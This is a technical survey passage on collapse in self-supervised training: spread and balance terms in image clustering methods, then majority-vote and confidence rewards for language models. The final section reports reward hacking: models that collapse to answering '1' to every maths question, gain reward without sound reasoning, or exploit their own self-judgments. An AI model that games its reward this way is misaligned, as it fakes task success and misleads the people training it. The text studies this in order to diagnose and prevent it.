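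Dinh and Vo did not train a network with SIGReg, so its effect on text remains a prediction. They did train a text version of JEPA without a spread term, which collapsed and scored 50.0% on film reviews, no better than guessing. VICReg and Barlow Twins, which have spread terms, scored 63.1% and 64.3%. BERT, which predicts a probability for each possible word instead of a single embedding, scored 81.9%.

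Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, show that prediction error and SIGReg can both be at their minimum while the encoder discards the information that matters most. For example, a machine may have one quantity that doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it, and another that halves at every step apart from the effect of the controller's actions. An encoder with one output can represent the second quantity, rescaled to a variance of 1, and ignore the first. If the second quantity is normally distributed, SIGReg is at its minimum, and the next embedding is exactly predictable from the current one and the action. But a controller that receives only this embedding cannot detect that the first quantity is growing.

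The proof shows that such systems exist, not that training always ends in this solution, and it covers linear systems whose embedding has fewer dimensions than the system itself. If the embedding had a dimension for every quantity, the Gaussian target would force the encoder to keep them all. When there are fewer dimensions, the encoder must still fill them, but the target doesn't determine which quantities it keeps.

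Controllers built on embeddings trained with SIGReg failed to stabilize two linear systems, one of them a simplified model of a pole balanced on a cart. Toso and colleagues then used a loss term that trains the network to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings, which requires the embeddings to encode whatever the actions can change. With this term, the controllers stabilized both systems.

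## Terms that make a network use all answers equally often

Spread terms apply to embeddings, but a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of answers or clusters can also collapse, by choosing the same one every time. Balance terms discourage this by penalizing uneven use of the answers, so they also penalize correct answers if some of them are much more common than others.

### How confidence alone removes a class

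A classifier is least certain about examples near the boundary between two classes. Lowering the average entropy of its predictions therefore tends to move the boundary to a region with few examples, which is often the right place for it. Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010), in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, point out that without labels, a classifier can also lower the entropy by removing the boundary. In their example, the points form three clusters, and rewarding confidence alone makes categories disappear.

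The same can happen when someone adapts a deployed classifier to new conditions by minimizing entropy on unlabelled data. Suppose 60% of the new examples have a score of +1, which the sigmoid turns into a 73% chance of "yes", and 40% have a score of −1. Suppose also that the adaptation adjusts only a number b, which is added to every score. Gradient descent on the entropy moves a score z away from zero at a rate of z × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The average push on b is then 0.6 × 0.197 − 0.4 × 0.197 = 0.039, so b rises. This moves the "no" scores closer to zero, which weakens their downward push on b. Once b passes 1, those scores are positive too, and the classifier labels every example "yes" with growing confidence.

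Collapse can be avoided if the adaptation can also multiply all scores by an adjustable factor that starts at 1. The two groups then move apart and both keep their answers. Still, Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Information Maximization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* that minimizing entropy can easily send all examples to one arbitrary class, and they avoid using it directly.

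### Firm but fair

Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1991), in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, proposed training a classifier without labels by maximizing

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The first part is the balance term and the second rewards confidence. They called the combination "firm but fair" and derived it as the mutual information between input and output. For a yes-or-no question, with entropies in nats (natural logarithms), it takes these values:

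| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every example | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Certain "yes" for every example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, half "yes" and half "no" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% certain, half "yes" and half "no" | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A network that makes the same prediction for every input scores zero, because its average prediction is the same as each individual one. The difference is never negative, so complete collapse always gets the lowest possible score.

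A high score does not show that the classes mean anything. Bridle and colleagues trained a classifier with ten classes on 30 points from a single round cloud with no groups in it, and the classifier still divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. They warn that a flexible classifier can reach the maximum score with any confident division into equal parts, however implausible. Farquhar and colleagues showed that all patterns of yes-or-no answers tie under the CCS loss. For 20 examples there are 1,048,576 patterns, and adding a balance term would still leave a tie between the 184,756 patterns (about 18%) that have ten of each answer.

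Gomes and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large weights, which favours simple boundaries. On the points with three clusters, they started with 50 categories and ended with three in use. The penalty outweighed the balance term, since three equal groups have an entropy of only 1.10 nats, compared with 3.91 for fifty. In a test on 1,400 photographs from four classes, the result matched the true classes best when the method found four clusters. Each class had 350 photographs, so the test did not challenge the assumption of equal sizes.

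### Equal assignment, mean entropy and centring

Later image methods combine balance with agreement between views. A division of the images then scores well only if it stays the same when the images are cropped and recoloured, which excludes many arbitrary divisions. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduces SwAV, which learns one vector, called a prototype, for each cluster. SwAV assigns the images in a batch to the prototypes in equal proportions, then trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view.

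To compute the assignments, SwAV starts with e^(similarity/ε) for each image and prototype. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm then alternately rescales these values so that every prototype gets the same total and each image's shares sum to one. Three rounds are enough in practice. For example, suppose four images have starting values that favour prototype A over prototype B by 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Normalising each image separately would give A shares of 94%, 89%, 80% and 67%. After the rescaling, A's shares are 74%, 59%, 41% and 26%. The order is the same, but two images now have a larger share for B, even if all four show the same kind of object.

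Equal totals do not exclude every constant solution. If all images have the same embedding, the algorithm gives each image equal shares of all prototypes, which satisfies the constraint. Caron and colleagues report that training generally ends this way when ε is high. A low ε magnifies small differences between images. Halving ε in the example changes the shares to 89%, 67%, 33% and 11%.

The batch must also be large enough. SwAV had about 3,000 prototypes, and a batch of 256 images is too small to use them all equally. So for small batches, Caron and colleagues add about 3,000 stored embeddings from recent batches to the calculation.

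Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*, use a penalty instead of a constraint. Their method, MSN, hides parts of one view and trains the network to give it the same cluster probabilities as the complete other view. The loss is

average of H(p⁺, p) − λ × H(p̄)

where p is the prediction for the partly hidden view, p⁺ is the target from the complete view, and p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. H(p̄) is the entropy of that average. H(p⁺, p) is the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the target plus a measure of how far the prediction is from it. When the two agree and λ = 1, the loss is the criterion of Bridle and colleagues with its sign reversed.

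MSN makes its targets more confident by sharpening them, which means lowering the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Halving the temperature changes a prediction of 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%. The paper proves that sharpening and the entropy term together rule out collapse, and reports that training without sharpening can collapse.

DINO, the averaged-teacher method described earlier, has no balance term in its loss. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, sharpen the teacher's output and centre it by subtracting a running average of the teacher's scores over past batches. Removing either step caused collapse. The entropy of the teacher's output fell to zero without centring, as one cluster took all the probability, and rose to its maximum without sharpening, as the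 probability was spread equally across the clusters for every image.

Suppose there are two clusters and the first scores 0.1 higher on every image. The student's temperature of 0.1 gives the first cluster a probability of 73%, but the teacher's temperature of 0.04 gives it 92%. The student learns to match the higher figure, and the teacher slowly follows the student, so the lead grows. Centring removes any lead that all images share. But if all images have identical scores, centring reduces every score to zero, which makes the probabilities equal. Jha and colleagues confirmed the first kind of collapse, in which one cluster dominates, on ImageNet-100, where DINO's average output grew rapidly without centring.

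Centring gives weaker protection against collapse than the Sinkhorn calculation. SwAV, which uses Sinkhorn, works without an averaged teacher, but DINO, which uses centring, had an accuracy of only 0.1% without one. With the teacher, a linear classifier was about equally accurate with either method, reaching 76.1% with centring and 76.0% with Sinkhorn. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), iBOT, an extension of DINO, keeps both centring and sharpening.

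Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, derive centring from the assumption that clusters are equal in size. They start with a loss that rewards agreement between teacher and student and a high entropy of the average assignment. The solution is to divide each of the teacher's probabilities by that cluster's average share, then rescale the results to sum to one. Dividing by a share is the same as subtracting its logarithm from the score. Replacing the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms then gives centring.

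This last step is an approximation, so centring only moves the shares towards equality. Suppose the teacher scores A 0.1 higher than B on 90% of images and 0.1 lower on the rest. A's average lead is 0.08. Subtracting it leaves A ahead by 0.02 on the 90% and behind by 0.18 on the rest. At a temperature of 0.04, the average probability of A falls from 84% to 56%, but A still scores higher than B on 90% of images.

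### When nine answers in ten are "no"

Suppose that the correct answer is "no" for 90% of the examples. A perfect and fully confident classifier then has an average prediction of 90% "no", which has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If another classifier confidently splits the examples in half by an irrelevant feature, such as whether a photograph has a warm or a cool colour cast, the entropy of its average prediction is 0.69 nats. Both classifiers are fully confident, so the second scores 0.37 nats higher on the firm-but-fair criterion. It would still score higher if it were only 88% sure of the irrelevant feature on each example.

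Agreement between views helps only if the irrelevant feature changes from one view to the other. Because both classifiers are fully confident, the even split scores better at any positive weight on the balance term. Reducing that weight narrows the margin but also weakens the penalty for complete collapse.

A classifier could also keep the relevant feature and move its threshold until half its answers are "yes". If only 10% of the correct answers were "yes" and it still recognized all of them, its accuracy would be 60%, and four in five of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

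Using more clusters than classes reduces the problem. With ten equal clusters, nine could share the "no" examples and one could hold all the "yes" examples. This may partly explain why SwAV does well with 3,000 prototypes on a data set of 1,000 classes. But a class that makes up 1% of the examples would still be too small to fill one of ten clusters.

### Why several methods favour equal clusters

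In their paper on the hidden uniform cluster prior, Assran and colleagues argue that the assumption also underlies some methods without an explicit balance term. They relate several losses to K-means, which divides points into K groups to minimize the sum of squared distances between the points and their group's centre. K-means works best when the groups are round and about equally large.

When classes differ in size, k-means can split the common class instead of isolating the rare one. Suppose 90 points from one class are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and 10 points from a second class lie at 12. Separating the classes correctly gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of about 750. K-means minimizes this total, which falls to about 353 if the large class is cut at 5 and its upper half is grouped with the small class.

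They argue that SwAV is a version of K-means with strictly equal groups, and that MSN is a version with soft membership and a penalty on unequal groups. The match for MSN is not exact, because it uses cross-entropy instead of squared distance. VICReg matches K-means with an extra term if its agreement term far outweighs its spread terms, and SimCLR does so under further conditions. Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*, dispute earlier claims that entropy-based clustering is equivalent to K-means, at least for linear classifiers with a softmax.

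Assran and colleagues' experiments do not depend on this equivalence. In the previous section's test, which filled each batch with only a few classes, MSN lost as much ImageNet accuracy as VICReg when each batch held two classes. SimCLR, VICReg and MSN also became 8.0 to 17.3 points worse at recognizing plant and animal species, while their estimates of distance in images barely changed and sometimes improved.

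The clusters suggest a reason. Many of MSN's prototypes corresponded to particular kinds of object when batches were ordinary, but to shape, pose or texture when each batch contained only two classes. A network that must divide pictures of two kinds of object among many clusters has to use such differences. The data set as a whole was still balanced, so this experiment tests the composition of batches and not a shortage of some classes overall.

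In another experiment, Assran and colleagues did vary the overall frequencies. They placed a handwritten digit in the corner of small grey photographs, with the frequency of the k-th digit proportional to 1/√k. The most common digit was on 20% of the images and the rarest on 6%, and the entropy of the digits was 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. When MSN favoured equal clusters, the network still discarded the digit, and images with similar embeddings had different digits. When the balance term used the true frequencies instead, such images had the same digit.

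### A target other than equal shares

Assran and colleagues allow unequal frequencies by replacing the entropy term with λ × KL(p̄ ‖ π), where π is a chosen distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p̄ₖ/πₖ) under p̄, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. Gomes and colleagues had proposed the same substitution in 2010. Both groups suggested power laws for π, in which a few clusters are large and many are small.

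For the example with 90% "no", the divergence in nats is:

| Classifier | Equal target | Target of 90% "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.37 | 0 |
| Even split by an irrelevant feature | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always "no" | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Always "yes" | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The correct target removes the reward for an even split. It also distinguishes "yes" from "no", which an equal target cannot do. But it lowers the penalty for always answering "no" from 0.69 to 0.11, so it protects much less against collapse to the common class. It also does not identify which examples should be "yes", because answering "yes" to any 10% of them would satisfy it.

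Assran and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. They compared equal shares with the true class frequencies and with a power law that makes the size of the k-th cluster proportional to 1/k^0.25. They also tried the power law on ImageNet, where classes are about equally common. The table shows the results on later tasks, where higher scores are better.

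| Training images | Target | Species | CIFAR-100 | Places | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Equal | 29.1 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| iNaturalist | True frequencies | 32.1 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 59.1 |
| iNaturalist | Power law | 30.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | Equal | 41.9 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet | Power law | 22.0 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 65.8 |

On iNaturalist, using the true class frequencies improved species recognition by 3.0 points, and using a power law as a rough guess at their shape improved it by 1.0. On ImageNet, the same guess lowered recognition by 19.9 points. The guess does not look extreme, since with 1,000 clusters the largest would be only 5.6 times the size of the smallest. The two data sets used encoders of different sizes, so the results are not strictly comparable, but someone who does not know whether the classes are balanced risks far more by assuming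 a power law than by assuming equal shares. Assran and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

### Where the frequencies come from

Finding the exact frequency of each answer normally requires labels, though captions or hashtags may give rough frequencies. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for 10% of examples, labelling 100 random examples estimates that frequency with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Those labels also show which examples are "yes", so using them only to estimate a frequency would waste most of their information. Replacing equal frequencies with estimated ones makes more sense when the estimates come from elsewhere, such as published statistics on how common a disease is, though these may not apply to the patients of a particular hospital.

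Other methods estimate the frequencies during training. *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) clusters the images at intervals and uses the estimated class sizes to set the Sinkhorn target. According to the paper, clustering struggles to recover the true distribution, so the method does not use the raw estimate as the target. It also trains on labels for some of the images. Each estimate depends on embeddings that the previous target helped to shape. If the network has already merged a rare class with a common one, clustering its embeddings is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

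Fillioux and colleagues avoid estimating frequencies and use a gentler penalty. They replace the entropy of the average prediction with

(1 − Σ pₖ^α) / (α − 1)

where pₖ is the average share of class k. This approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. Equal shares still give the highest value, so the preference for equal classes remains, but there is less pressure to fill a nearly empty class. For a tiny shift of probability from a class with a 30% share to one with 0.1%, ordinary entropy rises at a rate of ln(0.3/0.001) = 5.7 per unit of probability. With α = 2, the rate is 2 × (0.3 − 0.001) = 0.6.

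Fillioux and colleagues tested this on images of tissue samples from four hospitals, training on three and testing on the fourth. With an average of five labelled images per class and hospital, accuracy was 61.0% without a balance term, 66.0% with ordinary entropy and 68.3% with the gentler version. With ten, the figures were 69.2%, 72.6% and 73.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having either balance term. They had deliberately made the labelled images unbalanced, so ordinary entropy may have helped by counteracting a bias towards the classes with many labels. They chose α with a validation set, and the best value differed between tissue and retina images.

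Another option is to keep the target and change the data. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) clusters the training images, estimates which clusters contain rare classes and adds images from outside the data set that resemble them. This requires a suitable collection of outside images, and choosing which to add still depends on clustering to find the rare classes.

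## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A balance term requires a fixed list of answers and an estimate of how common each one is. A language model learning to solve mathematics questions has neither, because the answer can be any number. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on unlabelled questions with a majority-vote reward, which is given to each sampled answer that matches the model's most common answer to that question. This reward has sometimes raised test scores about as much as training on correct answers, but it has also produced a model that answered "1" to every question.

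### One round of training

Reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and outputs with below-average reward less likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the majority-vote version as a loop:

1. Take a batch of questions and sample several worked solutions to each (32 in their experiments).
2. Extract the final answers and use the most common one as the label for that question.
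3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model once, then use the updated model to answer and label the next batch.

The method relies on the vote being more accurate than a single sample. This is often true because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers.

Suppose that for one question, 40% of the samples are right and 60% share one wrong answer. The wrong answer becomes the label, so the average reward is 0.6. Compared with this average, each wrong sample scores +0.4 and each right one −0.6. Let each answer have its own adjustable score, which the softmax function turns into a probability. The usual update moves an answer's score by the step size times its share of the samples times its reward relative to the average:

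- wrong answer: 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24
- right answer: 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24

With the correct label, the update would have had the same size and the opposite direction. If the step size is 1 and the samples always match the probabilities exactly, the percentages develop as follows:

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 70.8 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 94.6 | 5.4 |

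The updates shrink as the samples become unanimous, because every sample then has the average reward. Later updates for this question do not restore the right answer.

If the wrong samples disagreed instead, with the same 60% spread evenly over six answers, the right answer would win the vote with 40%. Its score would rise by 0.24, and each wrong answer's score would fall by 0.04. The model therefore must give the right answer more often than any single wrong one, but it doesn't need to be right more than half the time.

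He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of this result for a single question. If the most common answer stays the same and its probability rises in every round, that probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right. Their formula for the speed of convergence assumes that each round fully solves the current optimization problem, whereas real training takes only one step toward the solution per round.

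### The same answer to every question

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself gets the highest possible reward on a question if it always gives the same answer, whatever that answer is. Any rule that assigns one fixed answer to each question is therefore optimal, even one that ignores the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "0" for every mathematics problem.

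This constant answer is optimal if the reward depends only on whether final answers to the same question match, the objective has no other term, and the network can produce the constant. Every sample then earns 1, the maximum reward. A perfect solver would also earn 1, so these conditions don't determine which of the two solutions training finds. Shafayat and colleagues expect it to find the constant when that is easier to learn than the task.

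Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by also scoring the reasoning. After each step of a solution, they measure which of the sampled final answers is most likely under the model. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the most likely. Volatility measures how late in the solution another answer was still more likely. Correct solutions tend to have high consistency and low volatility. The method, CoVo, combines the two measures into a reward and adds a bonus for less predictable text.

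A model can still collapse to a constant answer under the combined reward. If every sample ends in "0", no other answer competes with it, so consistency is 1, volatility is 0, and this part of the reward is at its maximum. Only the bonus or the path that training takes could prevent this collapse. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% after training with CoVo, two problems more than the 67.8% it scored with the majority-vote reward. With four methods that used correct answers, it scored 66.8% to 67.6%.

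### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition math problems, and tested it on problems from other competitions. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of training with labels, then declined as the majority-vote reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every question, alongside a few incoherent words. Those words differed between responses, so checking whether the text varied would not have revealed the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

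He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared majority vote with four confidence rewards, which are closely related to entropy minimization in classifiers, and tuned each method separately. Nearly all settings eventually degraded, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Majority vote and one of the confidence rewards degraded more slowly.

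A model's reward can rise without its reasoning improving, even when the reward is for correct answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models whose training reward quickly reached its ceiling tended to give correct answers after reasoning that didn't support them. These models had memorized answers to the training questions and improved little on new ones.

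Rewarding agreement can stop improving accuracy even if the model doesn't collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tracked the share of samples that matched the vote. This share rose much faster than in training with correct answers. When it reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off too, having risen from 7.5% to 22.1%. Accuracy reached 62.7% in training with the correct answers to the same problems, but this is an upper limit and not a fair comparison, because the model was tested on answers it had trained on.

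### Where the reward helps

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and on 919 older AIME problems. On both sets, training with majority vote matched the peak accuracy of training with labels, within statistical uncertainty. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets. But even on MATH, accuracy fell when training continued past two passes.

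The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training remained stable on subsets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on those of 512 or more. With few problems, the model can settle on one answer to each, after which the samples agree and the updates stop. With a large supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any change that makes the samples agree on unseen problems, and giving the same answer to every problem does this for all of them at once. He and colleagues found that the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

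They then selected 32 problems on which the original model's vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the correct answer, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. This is surprising if the model learns from the labels. The early gains may come from learning to present answers in the right format, an explanation He and colleagues take from earlier work.

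An improvement in a Qwen model is weak evidence that a majority-vote reward will help other models. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones, and methods that succeeded on one family of models often failed on another. In their own experiments, Qwen models improved on mathematics and science with rewards derived from their own outputs, but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text. Llama models did not improve. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. Llama-3.2-3B also improved with these rewards when they first trained it on worked reasoning, and further training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

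He and colleagues suggest using the collapse itself to compare starting models. They count the training steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give. This took between 14 and 195 steps across seven models, and the models that took longer to collapse gained more from training with labels. The training needs no correct answers, but the agreement is defined by comparison with them, even though He and colleagues describe the measure as not needing them.

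### Why wrong votes can cancel

For a single question, the majority vote can only strengthen a preference the model already has. Yet in an earlier study, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer to many questions must have changed from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches.

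Each question contributes its own gradient, and the update follows their sum. Where the vote is right, the gradient is the same as with a correct label. The two kinds of training therefore differ only by the errors from questions with wrong votes, and the effect of these errors depends on whether they point in the same direction. For B vectors with a typical length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ,

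squared length of the sum = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The sum grows only as the square root of B when the vectors are unrelated and ρ is zero, but it eventually grows in proportion to B when they share a direction.

Wilson and colleagues measured these alignments in Qwen3-4B-Base before training. On questions where the vote was right, the gradients from correct labels had an alignment of 0.022. The errors had an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, similar to that of a random reward. The table gives the combined length of the errors as a percentage of the length of the correct update, assuming that 30% of the votes in a batch are wrong and that the errors are as long as the correct gradients but perpendicular to their sum.

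| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors with an alignment of 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21 | 35 |
| 2,560 | 7 | 31 |

Larger batches make unrelated errors negligible, but errors that share a direction as strongly as the correct gradients never fall below 30%.

The main test covered five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Wilson and colleagues split the questions in half and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the correct-label update from the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine similarity was 0.600. Two correct-label updates, one from each half, had a similarity of 0.606, so replacing correct labels with votes made almost no difference to the similarity. After correction for the limited number of questions, the estimated similarity between the majority-vote and correct-label updates was 1 within error for all five models.

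They also examined 76 questions from the first training batch on which the vote was wrong. The update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because a question's own gradient has little effect on its answer. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, that gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on the question.

A further experiment separated the effect of how many rewards are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. In expectation, flipping a share ε of them at random only shortens the update to 1 − 2ε of its length, or 40% for ε = 0.3. Flipping the same share for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed the direction.

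These results concern single updates, and a full run with correct labels still ended ahead. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail when many questions share an error, as with a widespread misconception, and when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. A drift towards the answer "1" would also be a shared error, because once "1" wins the vote on many unrelated questions, their wrong labels all reward answering "1". This could explain why the collapse is so abrupt, though measurements from the first 20 steps of a healthy run can't confirm it.

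Batch size may also have contributed. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, but the shared direction of the correct gradients in Qwen3-4B-Base begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions. Small batches are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because errors can cancel over successive steps and the models differ.

### When a question locks in

In the worked example, the samples always matched the probabilities. In practice, the less likely answer sometimes wins the vote. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, a vote among 8 samples picks the right answer 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 32 samples, this falls to 13%. A few lucky votes early in training can make the right answer the more likely one, and the reward then raises its probability further.

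Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. Suppose that each answer has its own score, two answers start close together, and the step size η is small. The answer that starts second wins with approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

(initial gap between the two scores) / (σ√η)

where σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. In one of their examples, with eight samples per round and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time. A quarter of that step size would double the ratio and reduce the chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, which is an advantage only if the leader is right.

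In a real network the answers share weights, so an update that lowers the score of a third answer also changes the scores of the two leaders. If one leader is more closely tied to the unpopular answers, its score drops relative to the other leader's as theirs fall, and it can be expected to lose even if it starts slightly ahead. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, they had to multiply the step size in their formula by 12 to 40 to match the outcomes.

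They tested the full theory by training three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They fixed their predictions before training, without fitted constants, and the predictions of the winning answers were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets that they trained for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Each answer was a single symbol from a fixed list, so the theory may not carry over to long solutions with open-ended answers.

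Repetition probably reconciles this with the finding that a question's own label hardly affects its answer. In any one step, the label's effect is small compared with the combined effect of the other questions, but it has the same direction each time the question returns. The 32 problems with wrong votes are consistent with both accounts, since the model locked into wrong answers on the problems it saw repeatedly while improving on others.

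### Remedies and what they assume

One response is to compare votes across different wordings of a question. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes Co-Rewarding, which combines agreement across related questions with a slowly updated teacher. In a method called Co-Reward, according to the formula given by He and colleagues, an answer earns one point for matching the vote on the original question and another for matching the vote on a rephrased version. If the original wording misleads the model but the rephrased one does not, the wrong answer earns one point from the first vote and the right answer earns one from the second, so both receive the same reward. This assumes that the mistake depends on the wording. If the model makes the same mistake on both versions, the wrong answer still earns both points, as does answering "1" to every question.

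A slowly updated teacher can provide the labels, much like the averaged teachers in image training. This prevents a brief fluctuation in the model from immediately changing the labels, but if the model keeps drifting, the teacher eventually follows. Shafayat and colleagues instead had the original model label every question once and stored the results. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels. Giving the same answer to every question is no longer optimal with stored labels, because it earns a reward only on questions that happen to have that label. However, the labels never improve. A model that reproduced all of them would repeat every mistake, although the results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that it can learn something better than the labels if the mistakes are unrelated.

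*A penalty for leaving the starting model.* This penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original from the reward. For a single question on which the winning answer starts with probability p, the best probability under the penalty is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the example where the model starts with a 60% probability of giving the wrong answer, training raises that probability to 80% for β = 1 and to practically 100% for β = 0.1. The penalty limits this increase, but no value of β makes training favour the right answer.

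The penalty is usually larger for a constant answer than for the original model's most common answer to each question. If the original model answers "1" to a question 0.1% of the time, always answering "1" incurs a penalty of 6.9β. Always giving an answer that the original model gave 60% of the time incurs only 0.5β. Shafayat et al. used β = 0.001, so the difference is about 0.006, compared with a reward of 1 for agreement. This may be why the penalty didn't prevent the collapse. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original answers, including its mistakes. He et al. varied the penalty's strength among other settings, and nearly all runs still eventually degraded.

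*Early stopping.* In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the different test sets. They could therefore choose a good stopping point by holding out only 1% of the training problems, about 174, with correct answers. However, someone must be able to label a representative sample. That may not be possible for problems beyond human ability, which are a main reason for training without labels. Early stopping also preserves only the gains made before accuracy declines.

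Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of the DAPO dataset. They measured difficulty either by how often the original model solved each problem, which requires labels, or by how often its sampled answers agreed, which does not. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both reached accuracy comparable to that of training on the full set with correct labels. In the first version, the average reward soon settled near 0.9, so the model may have had little left to gain by collapsing. The researchers caution that longer training could still cause collapse. Choosing problems by agreement relies on the model usually being right when its answers agree.

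Yang and colleagues reduce the update for questions whose sampled answers include very few different ones. With 32 samples per question, the reduction applies when there are three or fewer different answers. Together with a more elaborate voting method, it raised accuracy from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024 and from 80.4% to 81.5% on MATH-500. The reduction slows lock-in, but it applies equally whether the most common answer is right or wrong. Because it counts answers within each question, it also doesn't reward the model for answering different questions differently.

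Most of these remedies work only if the starting model's most common answer is usually right, or if its wrong votes are unrelated. The survey notes that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. He and colleagues therefore see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They trained models on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, and let each model judge its own solutions. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. But arithmetic is unusually easy to check, and the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking instructions tested.

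In a position paper advocating consistency training for language models more generally, Pres and colleagues proposed two safeguards against evasive answers: a drift penalty like the one above and an added objective that rewards helpful, specific answers. The added objective would discourage a model from declining every question, but the collapsed mathematics model gave a specific answer, "1". Shafayat and colleagues had also already excluded responses without a recognizable answer from the vote. The added objective would reject "1" only if it assessed whether the answer fits the question.
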